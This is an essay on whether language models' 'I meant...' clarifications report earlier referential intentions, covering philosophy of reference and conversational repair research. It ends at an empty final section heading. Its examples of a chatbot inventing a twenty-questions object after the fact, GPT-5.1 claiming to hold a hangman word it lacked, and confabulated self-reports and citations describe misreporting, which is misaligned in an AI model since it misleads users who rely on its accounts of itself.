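# Do language models have determinate referential intentions that later clarifications can report?

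## The question and an example

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of the sentences they write are ambiguous, and a user who notices can ask which of two things the model meant. The model often answers with "I meant...". When a person says this, listeners take the answer seriously because they assume that the speaker had something in mind at the time and can say what it was. Philosophers call the intention to pick out a particular thing with a word or phrase a *referential intention*, and the thing that the words pick out on that occasion their *referent*. They disagree about whether language models have such intentions. Whether a model's later answer depends on anything that happened inside it when it wrote the words is a separate and partly empirical question.

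*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) contains a good test case. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about a woman's retirement as chief executive and ends it with "She left the company in a strong position." This could mean that the company was doing well when she left or that she was well placed afterwards, and nothing earlier in the paragraph rules out either reading. A user then asks, "Which did you mean?", and the model replies that it meant the company was in good shape when she retired.

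Millière and Buckner ask whether there is a fact of the matter about which reading the model meant. They doubt it, because on their account models lack the stable intentions that people have when they speak. Two years later, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) still say it is unclear whether a model can form even the modest intention to use a name for the same thing as the people it got the name from.

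The sentence about the chief executive has two readings because of its grammar. "She" and "the company" each have a clear referent, but "in a strong position" could describe either. A single word can also create two readings. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses the word to argue that the speaker's intention decides which meaning a sentence expresses. Both are cases of *ambiguity*, where the language itself supplies more than one meaning.

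An *underspecified* phrase, unlike an ambiguous one, has one clear meaning but leaves out a detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the case of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says that he is going to visit "one of my sisters". He may not have decided which sister to visit, so if someone asks which he means, he can sensibly answer "No particular one". That answer would be very odd about the bat, because people who use the word normally have one of its meanings in mind. The question is whether a model's ambiguous sentences are like a person's "bat", with one reading settled from the start, or whether the choice between readings was as open as the choice of sister.

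### How a model writes the sentence and the answer

Models process text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, which Millière and Buckner write as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The software then *samples* one token, which means picking it at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Because sampling involves chance, the same request can produce different text.

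The model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the two readings of the sentence about the chief executive consist of the same tokens in the same order, so sampling doesn't choose between them. If the model does select a reading, the selection has to show up in its *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, or stage, of the computation. This is a reasonable place to look because the model uses other tokens to adjust each token's numbers from layer to layer. This lets it identify the class as what "it" refers to in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

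When the user asks which reading the model meant, the model receives the *transcript*, which is the text of the conversation so far, including the model's earlier sentence and the new question. It produces its reply token by token, as it did the sentence. It may also use stored results of its earlier computation, known as the key-value cache.

Who "you" refers to is a further complication. After its initial training on vast amounts of text, a model can continue any document, but it is not yet a helpful conversational partner. To make it one, developers present the conversation as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, have the model write the assistant's lines, and train it further until it writes the kind of lines they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the trained model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story.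 They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) likewise describes the trained model as good at predicting what the assistant character might say.

The intention, if there is one, might belong to the model or to the character it simulates. A novelist can give a character an ambiguous line and never decide what the character meant by it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), which defends the reality of the characters that models simulate, says that platforms like ChatGPT typically use several models to simulate one character. The model that answers a user's question about a sentence may therefore not be the one that wrote it, though the user sees a single assistant.

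The comparison with a character also explains why a fluent answer is weak evidence of an earlier intention. A cooperative assistant asked "Which did you mean?" would name a reading, so a model that predicts the assistant's lines well will tend to name one too, whether or not anything in it had selected a reading beforehand.

### Three things the answer could be

The reply "I meant that the company was in a strong position" may be a *report*. In that case, something in the model selected the company reading when it wrote the sentence, and the reply matches that state and causally depends on it. If the model had selected the other reading, it would have given the other answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets similar conditions, called "accuracy" and "grounding", for any description that a model gives of its own internal state. Accuracy alone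 is not enough. In Lindsey's example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its developers trained it to say so, without having inspected anything. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection between the internal state and what the model says about it.

The same reply may be a *reconstruction*, which the model infers from the transcript as any competent reader could. Paragraphs about retiring executives often end with the state of the firm, so the company reading is the better guess. Even if the guess matches a reading the model had selected, it is not a report, because the earlier state played no part in producing it. Lindsey excludes such cases with a condition called "internality", which requires that the internal state's influence on the description not run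 through the model's own output.

The earlier state does affect the reply through the output, because it caused the sentence, which is part of the transcript that causes the reply. But an ambiguous sentence is the same string of words whichever reading lay behind it, so it cannot show which reading that was. Neighbouring sentences might. If the model had gone on to list the job offers she received, for example, the list would suggest that she was the one in a strong position. But anyone can read those sentences, and the model has no special authority about them.

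Or the reply may be a *stipulation*, which settles the meaning from now on, whether or not the model had selected one before. People do this openly when they agree halfway through a project that "delivery" will mean arrival at the warehouse. A model can stipulate a meaning while phrasing it as a recollection. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. According to the paper, a chatbot doesn't commit to an object at the start. Each answer rules out some objects, and at the end the chatbot makes up one that fits the answers so far, so regenerating its last reply may produce a different object.

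That example is from 2023. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a newer one. GPT-5.1, acting as host, announced that it was thinking of a secret word, drew five blanks and told the player that the word had no "A" in it. The player then paused the game and asked for complete honesty. GPT-5.1 replied that it had no word stored anywhere and that its claim to be thinking of one had been role-play. This confession also deserves some caution, because GPT-5.1 could have produced a correct account of itself solely from text about language models in its training data, as in Lindsey's transformer example. Hangman is also an easier case for the sceptic than the ambiguous sentence. The host needs no particular word to draw five blanks, whereas a model that has just written several sentences about a company's fortunes may well have been representing the company as the thing in a strong position.

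All three routes can end in the same words, so the words do not show which route the model took. The quality of the clarification does not show this either. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions from users, requires a clarification to determine a single answer and preserve the meaning of the original. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" leaves open which adaptation the user has in mind. Adding "the 1967 animated film" meets both requirements, whereas asking instead who voiced Mowgli in that film determines an answer but changes the question. By analogous standards, "I meant the company" is a good clarification because it leaves only one reading, which the original sentence allowed. "I meant that she was in a strong position" would be equally good. A user can apply these standards to judge whether a clarification fits the sentence, but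 a report, a reconstruction and a stipulation can all fit it.

Asking the model "Are you sure that's what you meant?" doesn't settle the question, because its answer could also have come about in any of the three ways. Lindsey points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from *confabulation*, in which a model invents a sincere-sounding account of itself. Lindsey instead alters a model's activations and checks whether its answers change.

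### Why it matters to someone relying on the answer

A model's mistake about what it meant usually matters more in an instruction than in a sentence about a retired executive. Suppose a model has drafted ten steps for tidying up a firm's records, and step four says "Delete the backups of the accounts from 2019." The phrase "from 2019" could describe the accounts or the backups. When the user asks, the model says it meant backups made in 2019. If this is a report, the user also learns something about the other nine steps, because the model probably wrote them with the same reading in mind. If it is a reconstruction, the user has a second reader's opinion, perhaps a good one, but step seven may still assume the other reading. If it is a stipulation, the model has in effect issued a new instruction, and the user should check the remaining steps against it before deleting anything.

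The same problem arises with citations. Suppose a model credits a claim to "Smith's 2019 paper", but Smith published two papers that year. If asked which one it meant, a model that reconstructs its meaning will name whichever paper fits the sentence better. That may not be the paper the claim came from, if it came from a paper at all. When the model names the wrong source, saying "I meant" makes that source look more trustworthy than an admitted guess would.

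A similar risk arises when the user writes ambiguously. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, observe that models often commit to one interpretation of a request without mentioning it, which frustrates users and creates safety risks when the interpretation is wrong. They train models to list the possible interpretations with an answer to each. A model could do the same for its own ambiguous sentences. This would openly be a reconstruction, and for many purposes it would serve the user better than an "I meant" that reports no earlier intention.

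### Four questions

Whether a clarification can be more than a reconstruction or a stipulation depends on the following:

1. Did the model select one reading when it wrote the sentence? If it did, the reading was *determinate* at that time.
2. Did whatever selected the reading last until the clarification?
3. Does the clarification depend on it?
4. Would such a state count as an intention?

A clarification is a report only if the model selected a reading, the selection lasted in some form, and the answer depends on it. These are facts about a computation, and experiments can test each one separately. The earlier conditions can hold without the later ones. A model might select the company reading as it writes but keep no trace of the selection beyond the words themselves. It might also keep a trace but still answer from the transcript, because the transcript is enough to produce a plausible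 reply.

Whether the state is an intention is a different kind of question. An activation pattern that makes the rest of the paragraph more likely to fit the company reading serves some of the functions of a human speaker's intention. Philosophers who require more of an intention, such as stability over time and a place among the speaker's other goals, could accept every experimental result and still deny that the model meant anything. How much they can reasonably require depends on what intentions contribute when people refer to things.

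## What fixes what a human speaker refers to

If a wedding guest says "He looks nervous", the rules of English limit "he" to a man or boy, but most weddings have many men and boys. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines which one "he" refers to. Others think linguistic rules determine this, or the causal history of the speaker's thought.

### Grice's nested intentions

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and there is still room. Grice called the bell's kind of meaning *non-natural* and tried to explain it by what people intend.

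A person can intend to make someone believe something without telling them anything. If I leave your handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect you, I haven't told the detective anything. This can be true even when the intention is open. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's purposes.

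Grice found the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife being embraced by Mr Y, he will become suspicious even if he thinks I left it out by accident. If I draw the same scene, he will become suspicious only if he thinks I am trying to inform him and not just doodling. On Grice's account, a speaker who means something by an utterance therefore intends three things:

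1. The audience will form a certain belief, or respond in some other way.
2. The audience will recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. This recognition will be part of the audience's reason for responding.

Philosophers have extended the definition from whole messages to single words. In one version, the wedding guest intends listeners to think of the groom, and to do so partly because they recognise that the guest wants them to.

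Grice thought that speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly, and he denied that speech involves "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Listeners presume that people mean what their words normally convey. Where there is doubt, they look for the meaning that fits the speaker's purposes, so they understand that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

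Grice noticed that when listeners later ask a speaker what he meant, the answer doesn't always come from memory. A philosopher who has to explain an unclear passage in an old work may in effect decide how readers should take it, which is a stipulation in the terms introduced earlier. Grice also described a man who plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but absent-mindedly carries it to the post. As he lifts his hand, he may conclude that he "must have been intending to put it in". This is a reconstruction from his own behaviour, much like one a bystander would make. People therefore give all three kinds of answer about their own intentions.

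### Referring with the wrong words

A speaker can have a particular person in mind and describe that person wrongly. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), the American philosopher Keith Donnellan used such mistakes to distinguish two uses of phrases like "Smith's murderer". Suppose we find Smith's body, don't know who killed him, and say "Smith's murderer is insane" because the crime was so brutal. We are talking about whoever killed him, which Donnellan called the *attributive* use. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and is behaving oddly in the dock. If we say "Smith's murderer is insane" and someone asks whom we mean, the answer is "Jones". This is the *referential* use, in which the description only serves to draw attention to a person.

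The difference is clear if Smith turns out to have killed himself. Our exclamation over the body was then not about anyone, but our remark at the trial was still about Jones, who could fairly complain that we had called him insane. Donnellan made the same point with the order "bring me the book on the table". If the only book is beside the table, a helper can fetch it and ask whether it is "the book you meant", and it may be. But if I give the order because I think someone has put a book on my antique table, where nothing should be, no book from elsewhere can be the one I meant.

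According to Donnellan, whether a speaker uses a description referentially or attributively depends on what the speaker intends on that occasion. He pointed out that the speaker's beliefs don't settle this, since a speaker can use a description attributively while believing that a certain person fits it. A detective who is convinced that Jones is guilty may still say "Smith's murderer was left-handed" about whoever did it.

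Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, accepted the examples but doubted that they revealed two meanings of the description. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), he described two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their language "Jones" names Jones, so Jones is the *semantic referent*, the thing the words pick out by the rules of the language. Smith is the *speaker's referent*, because he is the man they have noticed and want to discuss.

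Kripke explained both in terms of intentions. A speaker has a general intention to use "Jones" for Jones, and on a particular occasion may also have a specific intention to talk about the man with the rake. Normally both intentions pick out the same person, but here they pick out different people because the speakers wrongly believe that the man with the rake is Jones. Kripke then argued that this would happen in any language. Even if a community agreed that descriptions apply only to whatever fits them, its members would still make mistakes and use descriptions to talk about people who didn't fit them. Such cases therefore can't show that descriptions in English have two meanings.

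If one of the two later learns the truth and says "I meant the man with the rake", this may accurately report the speaker's reference, but it doesn't make "Jones" a name for Smith. Neither what the speaker refers to nor what the name refers to has to match what a listener could have worked out. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, calls what the publicly available cues indicate the speaker is referring to *public reference*. A listener has to rely on these cues unless the speaker can add something the cues leave out.

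Names also show that a speaker may need to know very little about someone to refer to them. In Kripke's view, someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still refer to Feynman, because the name reached them through a chain of earlier speakers. Each speaker in the chain intended to use it for the same person as the speaker before. Bianchi (2019) finds a tension between this view and attempts to explain reference by the speaker's state of mind. If the chain determines whom the name refers to, the speaker's mind contributes at most an intention to use the name as others do.

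### Pointing at the wrong picture

Words like "this" and "that" seem to leave more to the speaker. David Kaplan, an American philosopher of language, published the standard test case in 1978. In it, Kaplan has long had a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on the wall behind him. Without turning round, he points at the wall and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." But someone has secretly replaced the picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president.

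Kaplan concluded that he had said something false about the picture of Agnew, even though he was thinking of Carnap. The prankster might know what Kaplan wanted to say, but Kaplan had still failed to say it. In this case, Kaplan's gesture seems to determine what he referred to, despite his intention.

Pointing can't fix the reference by itself, though. When Kaplan points at his son and says "I love that", his finger is also aimed at the boy's jacket, a button on the jacket and the dog behind him. Kaplan allowed the speaker's intention to determine which of the things roughly where the finger points is the referent. He went further in a later essay, which Seltzer quotes. There he treats the speaker's "directing intention" as what fixes the reference, and the pointing as merely an outward expression of that intention.

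That change brings the original problem back, because Kaplan seems to have intended to point out the picture of Carnap. Tamburini (2024), in *Proximal intentions intentionalism*, examines a reply based on how people do one thing by doing another. A student who volunteers by raising a hand intends both to volunteer and to raise the hand. Similarly, Kaplan intends to express a thought about Carnap's picture by pointing at the picture behind him. According to this reply, the intention closest to the action fixes the reference. Kaplan's closest intention is to point at the picture behind him, which is the picture of Agnew.

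Tamburini argues that the reply fails. Kaplan points where he does because he believes that Carnap's picture is on the wall behind him. But that belief concerns a location, which also contains the frame and the nail. Narrowing the intention down to a picture requires his other beliefs, and some of those give the wrong result. If Kaplan believes that the thing behind him is a painting, but the picture of Agnew is a photograph, an intention to point at "the painting behind me" doesn't pick out that picture. Choosing only the beliefs that pick out Agnew's picture would be arbitrary.

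Whatever the right theory of "that", Kaplan can find out about the prank and truthfully say "I meant the picture of Carnap", because his intention was definite and he remembers it. If his verdict on the case is right, the sentence was still about Agnew's picture. A clarification can therefore accurately report what the speaker had in mind without identifying what the words referred to.

The speaker's intention can play a larger role with ambiguous words than in the Carnap case, where the gesture overrides it, because the language already allows both meanings. In another of Kaplan's examples, a haberdasher tells a banker "I am out of checks". The banker may need to know whether they are in the bank or the shop to work out whether the haberdasher means bank checks or checked suits. The haberdasher can clarify which was meant, but Kaplan noted that this would be a further statement, not part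 of the original one.

### Can a speaker mean anything at all?

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and explains that he meant "a nice knock-down argument". He thinks a word means whatever he chooses it to mean. In 1968 the philosopher Alfred MacKay accused Donnellan of ending up in the same position, a charge summarised in Woodfield's *On Referring Referentially*. If "Smith's murderer" can refer to an innocent man because the speaker has him in mind, it is hard to see what stops "the book" from referring to a rock the speaker has in mind.

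Donnellan replied that choosing a meaning is not the same as intending one. I can wish to fly by flapping my arms, but I can't intend to if I know I have no chance. Likewise, I can't intend you to understand "glory" as "a nice knock-down argument" unless I have some reason to think that you will. An Open University philosophy course defends Grice on the same ground, and Grice had already written that a speaker must assume "some chance" that the audience's recognition will play its part. The reply still allows some unusual meanings. Donnellan observed that readers who had followed the exchange would understand him if he finished with "There's glory for you".

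The philosopher Michael Devitt rejects the supposed limit on intentions, and in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020) he lists it among the mistakes of Grice's followers. Even if the limit is real, it depends on what speakers expect, and speakers can expect very silly things. The limit is still a useful test of some clarifications. If a manager writes "Delete the files" and later claims to have meant "Copy the files", colleagues can ask why anyone would have expected to be understood that way. But the test doesn't help with an ordinary ambiguity like the haberdasher's, because he could reasonably hope to be understood on either meaning of "checks".

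### Doing without referential intentions

Una Stojnić, a philosopher of language, argues in *Context and Coherence* (2021) that linguistic rules determine what pronouns refer to, independently of the speaker's intentions. Suppose someone says "Tom pushed Ben, and Sarah scolded him." If Sarah scolded him because of the push, "him" naturally refers to Tom. If the speaker is listing the bad things that happened to Ben that day, "him" refers to Ben. Linguists call such links between parts of a text *coherence relations*.

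On Stojnić's view, coherence relations belong to the grammar of a discourse, much as word order belongs to the grammar of a sentence. They raise or lower the prominence of the people and things mentioned, and a pronoun refers to the most prominent one that matches it in features such as gender and number. Pointing is another conventional way to make something prominent. The theory can therefore account for Kaplan's wall. He made the picture of Agnew prominent by pointing at it, so "that" referred to it.

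Something still has to determine whether the sentence about Tom and Ben describes a result or gives a list. Stojnić can treat these as two structures that share the same words, like the two meanings of "bat". The speaker's plans may then explain which structure the speaker produced, and that structure fixes the referent. If so, "I meant Ben" can still report which structure it was. Given the rules, the speaker needs no separate intention about "him", but some fact about the speaker must still distinguish the two readings.

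Devitt proposes instead that perception links a speaker's "that", "he" or "she" to its referent. The wedding guest sees the groom, the sight causes a thought about him, and the thought causes the word "he". On this view, the guest refers to the groom because the groom is at the start of that causal chain, so the guest doesn't also need to intend to refer to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes two more rivals to Grice's account, one based on the function of expressions and one on social norms. On the norm-based account, "I meant Ben" could be more a public commitment than a description of the speaker's mind, which would fit how people often negotiate meaning in conversation.

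### What makes "I meant him" true

Suppose that you are in pain while someone next door is tuning a piano, and you say "It'll soon stop." In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what distinguishes meaning the pain from meaning the piano. You could glance at the wall or picture the piano while talking about the pain, and you could mean the piano without doing either. Wittgenstein compares such a mental picture to an illustration in a story, which makes little sense until you know the story. He adds that God could not have seen whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds.

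Wittgenstein then imagines that you answer "I was thinking of the piano-tuning" and asks whether you are observing a connection that already existed or making one with these words. He suggests it might be both. You still can't say whatever you like, because according to Wittgenstein you are making a claim about the past. Your answer implies that you would have given a certain answer if someone had asked you at the time.

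This suggests a *counterfactual account*, on which you meant the piano if and only if you would have said "the piano" had someone asked you then. The account is attractive because people can usually say at once whom they meant, even when they don't remember thinking of that person. Knowing whom they meant may be more like knowing that they would have jumped into the water to save someone, a comparison Wittgenstein makes.

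As a definition, though, the account fails in two kinds of case. The man with three sisters who says he is going to visit one of them hasn't chosen which, but he dislikes seeming vague, so he would have named one on the spot if asked. The counterfactual is true even though he had no particular sister in mind. Someone who complains about "a certain colleague" may have one person in mind and yet, out of embarrassment, would have named another or nobody. What a speaker would have said is good evidence of what the speaker meant only if the question would have drawn out an answer the speaker already had and was willing to give.

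Elizabeth Anscombe explained in *Intention* (1957) why speakers seem to have special authority about what they meant. People know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Anscombe imagines a man going round a shop with a shopping list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man did. Similarly, a speaker who says "Ben" when she meant Tom knows whom she meant without studying her behaviour, and she corrects the word to fit her intention.

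One objection is that knowing what you intend differs from knowing whether you have done it. Kaplan can know without looking which picture he intends to point at, but he would have to turn round to know which one he is pointing at. Time also limits the speaker's authority. Anscombe's shopper still has the list in hand, whereas someone who says "I meant him" a week later is relying on memory. If memory fails, the speaker may fill the gap by working out what would have made sense.

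Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), without endorsing it. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you always meant another function, *quus*, and that to be faithful to your earlier usage you should have said 5. Kripke defines quus as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

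x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic can give "count" an equally strange interpretation, so it doesn't help to reply that you learned to add by counting. Kripke also rejects the counterfactual account, on which you meant addition because you would have said 125 if someone had asked you last week. He gives two reasons. First, your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime, but addition covers all numbers. Second, you are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit means addition and gets it wrong, but a definition based on what people would say counts those wrong answers as correct. The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is that no fact about the individual settles what they mean, and we say that someone means addition when their answers agree closely enough with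 the community's.

If the sceptic is right, no person's "I meant" has ever reported a private fact about meaning, so the argument gives no reason to trust one clarification less than another. Ordinary questions about meaning also demand much less. Someone who asks whether you meant the pain or the piano wants you to choose between those two, not to rule out every strange alternative, and your state at the time can easily distinguish them. If you said "It'll soon stop" and meant the piano, and the tuner packed up while your tooth still hurt, you would think you had been right.

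### When the speaker hasn't settled it

Sometimes a competent speaker has nothing definite to report. Ray Buchanan's *A Puzzle about Meaning and Communication* (2010) centers on a remark someone might make while getting ready for a party: "Every beer is in the bucket." The speaker is talking about a limited set of beers, perhaps all those they bought for the party or all those in the house. If there is an old bottle at the back of the fridge, the remark is true on the first reading and false on the second.

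On Grice's account, the speaker intends the listener to recognise a particular message. But the speaker has no reason to expect the listener to settle on one of these claims rather than the other, and the listener can understand the remark without doing so. As with Humpty Dumpty, people can't intend what they don't expect others to grasp, so an ordinary host can't mean either claim in particular. Buchanan concludes that speakers in such cases mean a type of proposition, which several more precise claims can fit, rather than a single proposition. If a guest finds the old bottle and asks "Did you mean that one too?", the host may have to decide whether the remark covered it.

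In *Felicitous Underspecification* (2021), Jeffrey King extends the point to words such as "we", "here" and "that". He argues that people can use these words properly even when nothing, including their intentions, selects a single referent. Suppose one of four friends at a party says "We should leave soon" without having considered whether "we" includes a cousin who came along. This causes no trouble until a taxi with four seats arrives. The speaker can then say "I meant the four of us", but before the taxi came, both groups were acceptable candidates.

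A speaker can also feel sure of having singled something out without having done so. Suppose a patient has met twin doctors, Anna and Maria, on different days and thinks they are one woman. The patient says "She's very good" and is baffled when a nurse asks which doctor that was. Tamburini reports that philosophers disagree about what such confused thoughts are about. Some say they are about nothing, some say they are partly about each twin, and others say they are about an object that doesn't exist. None of them says the thought is simply about one of the twins.

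### What an earlier state must be like

For "I meant him" to report an earlier state of the speaker, that state has to meet four conditions:

1. It distinguished between the readings in question when the person spoke. The host's state of mind didn't distinguish the beers bought for the party from all those in the house, though it did exclude the beers in the shop. Whether there is anything to report can therefore depend on what the listener asks.
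2. It helped to produce or guide the utterance. Grice noted that someone who announces that they will use a familiar word in a new sense may slip back into the old one. They can truthfully report the plan, but it wasn't what guided the word.
3. It was there before the question. The man with three sisters gives a sincere answer, but the question caused him to choose.
4. It, or a memory of it, leads to the later answer by a route other than the words and their setting. The man at the postbox doesn't meet this condition when he infers his intention from finding himself there.

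The state doesn't have to be a conscious thought, since a speaker can mean the piano without ever picturing it. It also doesn't have to include Grice's three intentions. Someone alone in the room can mutter "It'll soon stop" and mean the piano, even though there is no audience to recognize their intention.

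## How people clarify what they meant

When a listener misunderstands an ambiguous phrase, the speaker can usually correct the misunderstanding within seconds. Researchers who study recorded conversations call this *repair*, a term for any way of dealing with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. They have worked out who points out the problem, who fixes it and in what order, and these details affect how much a clarification reveals about what the speaker had in mind.

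### Three repairs in a kitchen

Suppose Ruth and Omar share a kitchen with a large frying pan and a small one. Ruth asks, "Is the large... the small pan clean?" She notices the wrong word herself and replaces it before Omar can answer, which is called *self-repair*.

The next day she asks, "Is the pan clean?" Omar asks, "Which one?" and she says, "The small one." This time the listener points out the problem and the speaker fixes it.

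The next day, she asks the same question and Omar says, "Yes, I washed it after I did the steaks." He cooked the steaks in the large pan, so Ruth can tell from his answer that he misunderstood her. She says, "No, I meant the other one." This is called a *third-position repair* because it comes third, after the question and the mistaken answer.

Self-repair seems to be the best evidence that a speaker had a referent in mind, since Ruth rejects "large" without any reaction from Omar. But she might have changed her mind mid-sentence. Many self-repairs don't replace a mistake. This is partly why Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose the word "repair" over "correction" in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). In one of their recordings, a speaker begins to say that "the bell" rang and restarts with "the doorbell", although either would have been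 right.

Schegloff and colleagues also found that speakers correct themselves much more often than others correct them. This is largely because speakers get the first chance to make a repair, either during their turn or in the short gap after it. Listeners then tend to wait a little before pointing out a problem, which gives the speaker more time.

When listeners do speak up, they usually point out the problem without correcting it. In a game of water tag, a boy counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Another child asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" and he repeats the mistake. A third child asks, "Eleven?" and he finally says "seven". The other children presumably knew what comes after six, but they left the correction to him. People do this even when the speaker has no special knowledge, so the custom isn't evidence that speakers know best what they meant.

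### "Which one?"

Requests like Omar's are common in very different languages. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied informal conversations between friends and relatives in 12 languages from eight language families, including Lao, Icelandic and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem, about one every 1.4 minutes. The count leaves out self-repair and third-position repair. It includes trouble with hearing, so it doesn't show how often people find a reference ambiguous.

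In every language, most of the requests were of three kinds. "Huh?" leaves open what the problem is, "Who?" asks about one part of what the speaker said, and "She had a boy?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Listeners generally made the most specific request they could, and fell back on "Huh?" and its equivalents when conditions were bad. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that the probability of such a request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when there was noise.

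The form of a clarification request affects what the answer can show about the speaker's original meaning. If Omar says "Huh?" and Ruth repeats "Is the pan clean?", the ambiguity remains. If he asks "Which one?", she has to name a pan herself. But if he asks "You mean the small one?", she only has to say yes. She might say it because she was thinking of the small pan all along, or because she wanted any clean pan and the small one would do.

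### "No, I meant the other one"

A reply normally shows how the person replying has understood the previous remark. If it shows a misunderstanding, the original speaker can step in. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this the last opportunity that conversation systematically provides for catching the problem. He found that third-position repairs draw on four parts, usually in this order:

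1. An opening, most often "No".
2. An acceptance such as "That's okay", which speakers use almost only when the other person has apologised or made an excuse for something the speaker wasn't complaining about.
3. A rejection of the misunderstanding, such as "I don't mean that".
4. The repair itself, which often begins with "I mean".

In a recording from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She tells him, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

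Schegloff found it striking that speakers can see how the other person has misread them. The press officer had roads in mind, yet she recognised at once that her question could also be about shelters. Even a speaker who reports an earlier state needs some of the skill used to reconstruct one, because she has to read her own words as someone else would.

People can use the same wording to back away from a remark. In a group therapy session, the therapist says that a teenager called Al tends to pull others onto his side as part of his "power drive". Roger, another member of the group, takes this as criticism and says that he does the same. The therapist replies, "I'm not criticizing." Schegloff treats this as a third-position repair. The reply alone doesn't show whether the therapist was accurately describing his earlier purpose or had been criticising Al and decided to withdraw the criticism.

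A repair can also succeed without settling what the speaker originally had in mind. In *Repair*, Albert and de Ruiter (2018) describe a mother who asks her daughter, who is watching television, to "switch that off". The daughter thinks she means the oven alarm. The mother explains that she meant the television, and they get on with setting the table. Albert and de Ruiter argue that repair serves to get a conversation moving again. People act as if they understand each other unless something suggests otherwise, without having to establish that their states of mind match.

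### A speaker with a plan

One explanation of what the mother is doing is that she had the television in mind from the start and her first attempt to direct her daughter to it failed. Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, built a computer program on this idea. In the program, a speaker who refers to something has a plan for getting the listener to identify it, and the plan includes the object itself. The speaker adds descriptive words until the following condition holds:

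Cand = [Object]

*Object* is the thing the speaker has in mind. *Cand* is the set of candidates, the things that fit the description as far as the speaker and listener both know. The condition is that the intended object is the only candidate left.

Heeman and Hirst demonstrate the program on a simplified version of a real conversation, in which someone mentions "the weird creature" in a room. The program plays the listener. It has stored information about two weird things, a fern in the corner and an aerial on the television. Changing the description changes the candidates:

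| Description | Candidates |
|---|---|
| the weird creature | fern, aerial |
| the weird creature in the corner | fern |
| the weird creature on the television | aerial |

The program rejects a description if nothing fits it and postpones judgement if too many things do. Two things fit "the weird creature", so it postpones judgement. It then arbitrarily picks one of them, the fern, and asks "In the corner?", which would single it out. The speaker answers, "No, on the television." The program replaces "in the corner" with "on the television" in the plan, finds that only the aerial fits, and replies "Okay". The two sides now share a description that identifies the aerial.

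Either person can revise the description in this way, but only the listener has to guess which object is meant. Heeman and Hirst write that the choice is "pre-determined" for the person who first referred to it. In the terms introduced earlier, "In the corner?" is an attempt at reconstruction, while "on the television" is a report, because the speaker's plan contained the aerial from the start and produced both descriptions. The program can't show that human speakers have such plans, because Heeman and Hirst built that assumption into it.

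In the original conversation, the listener asked "In the corner?" and the speaker made a noise that meant yes. The listener explained that the thing in the corner was just a fern, and the speaker said, "No, the one to the left of it." The speaker had probably been looking at the aerial the whole time, but had still agreed to a description that the listener took to mean the fern. Agreeing to a listener's suggestion is therefore weaker evidence of what a speaker meant than a description the speaker supplies.

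### Settling the reference together

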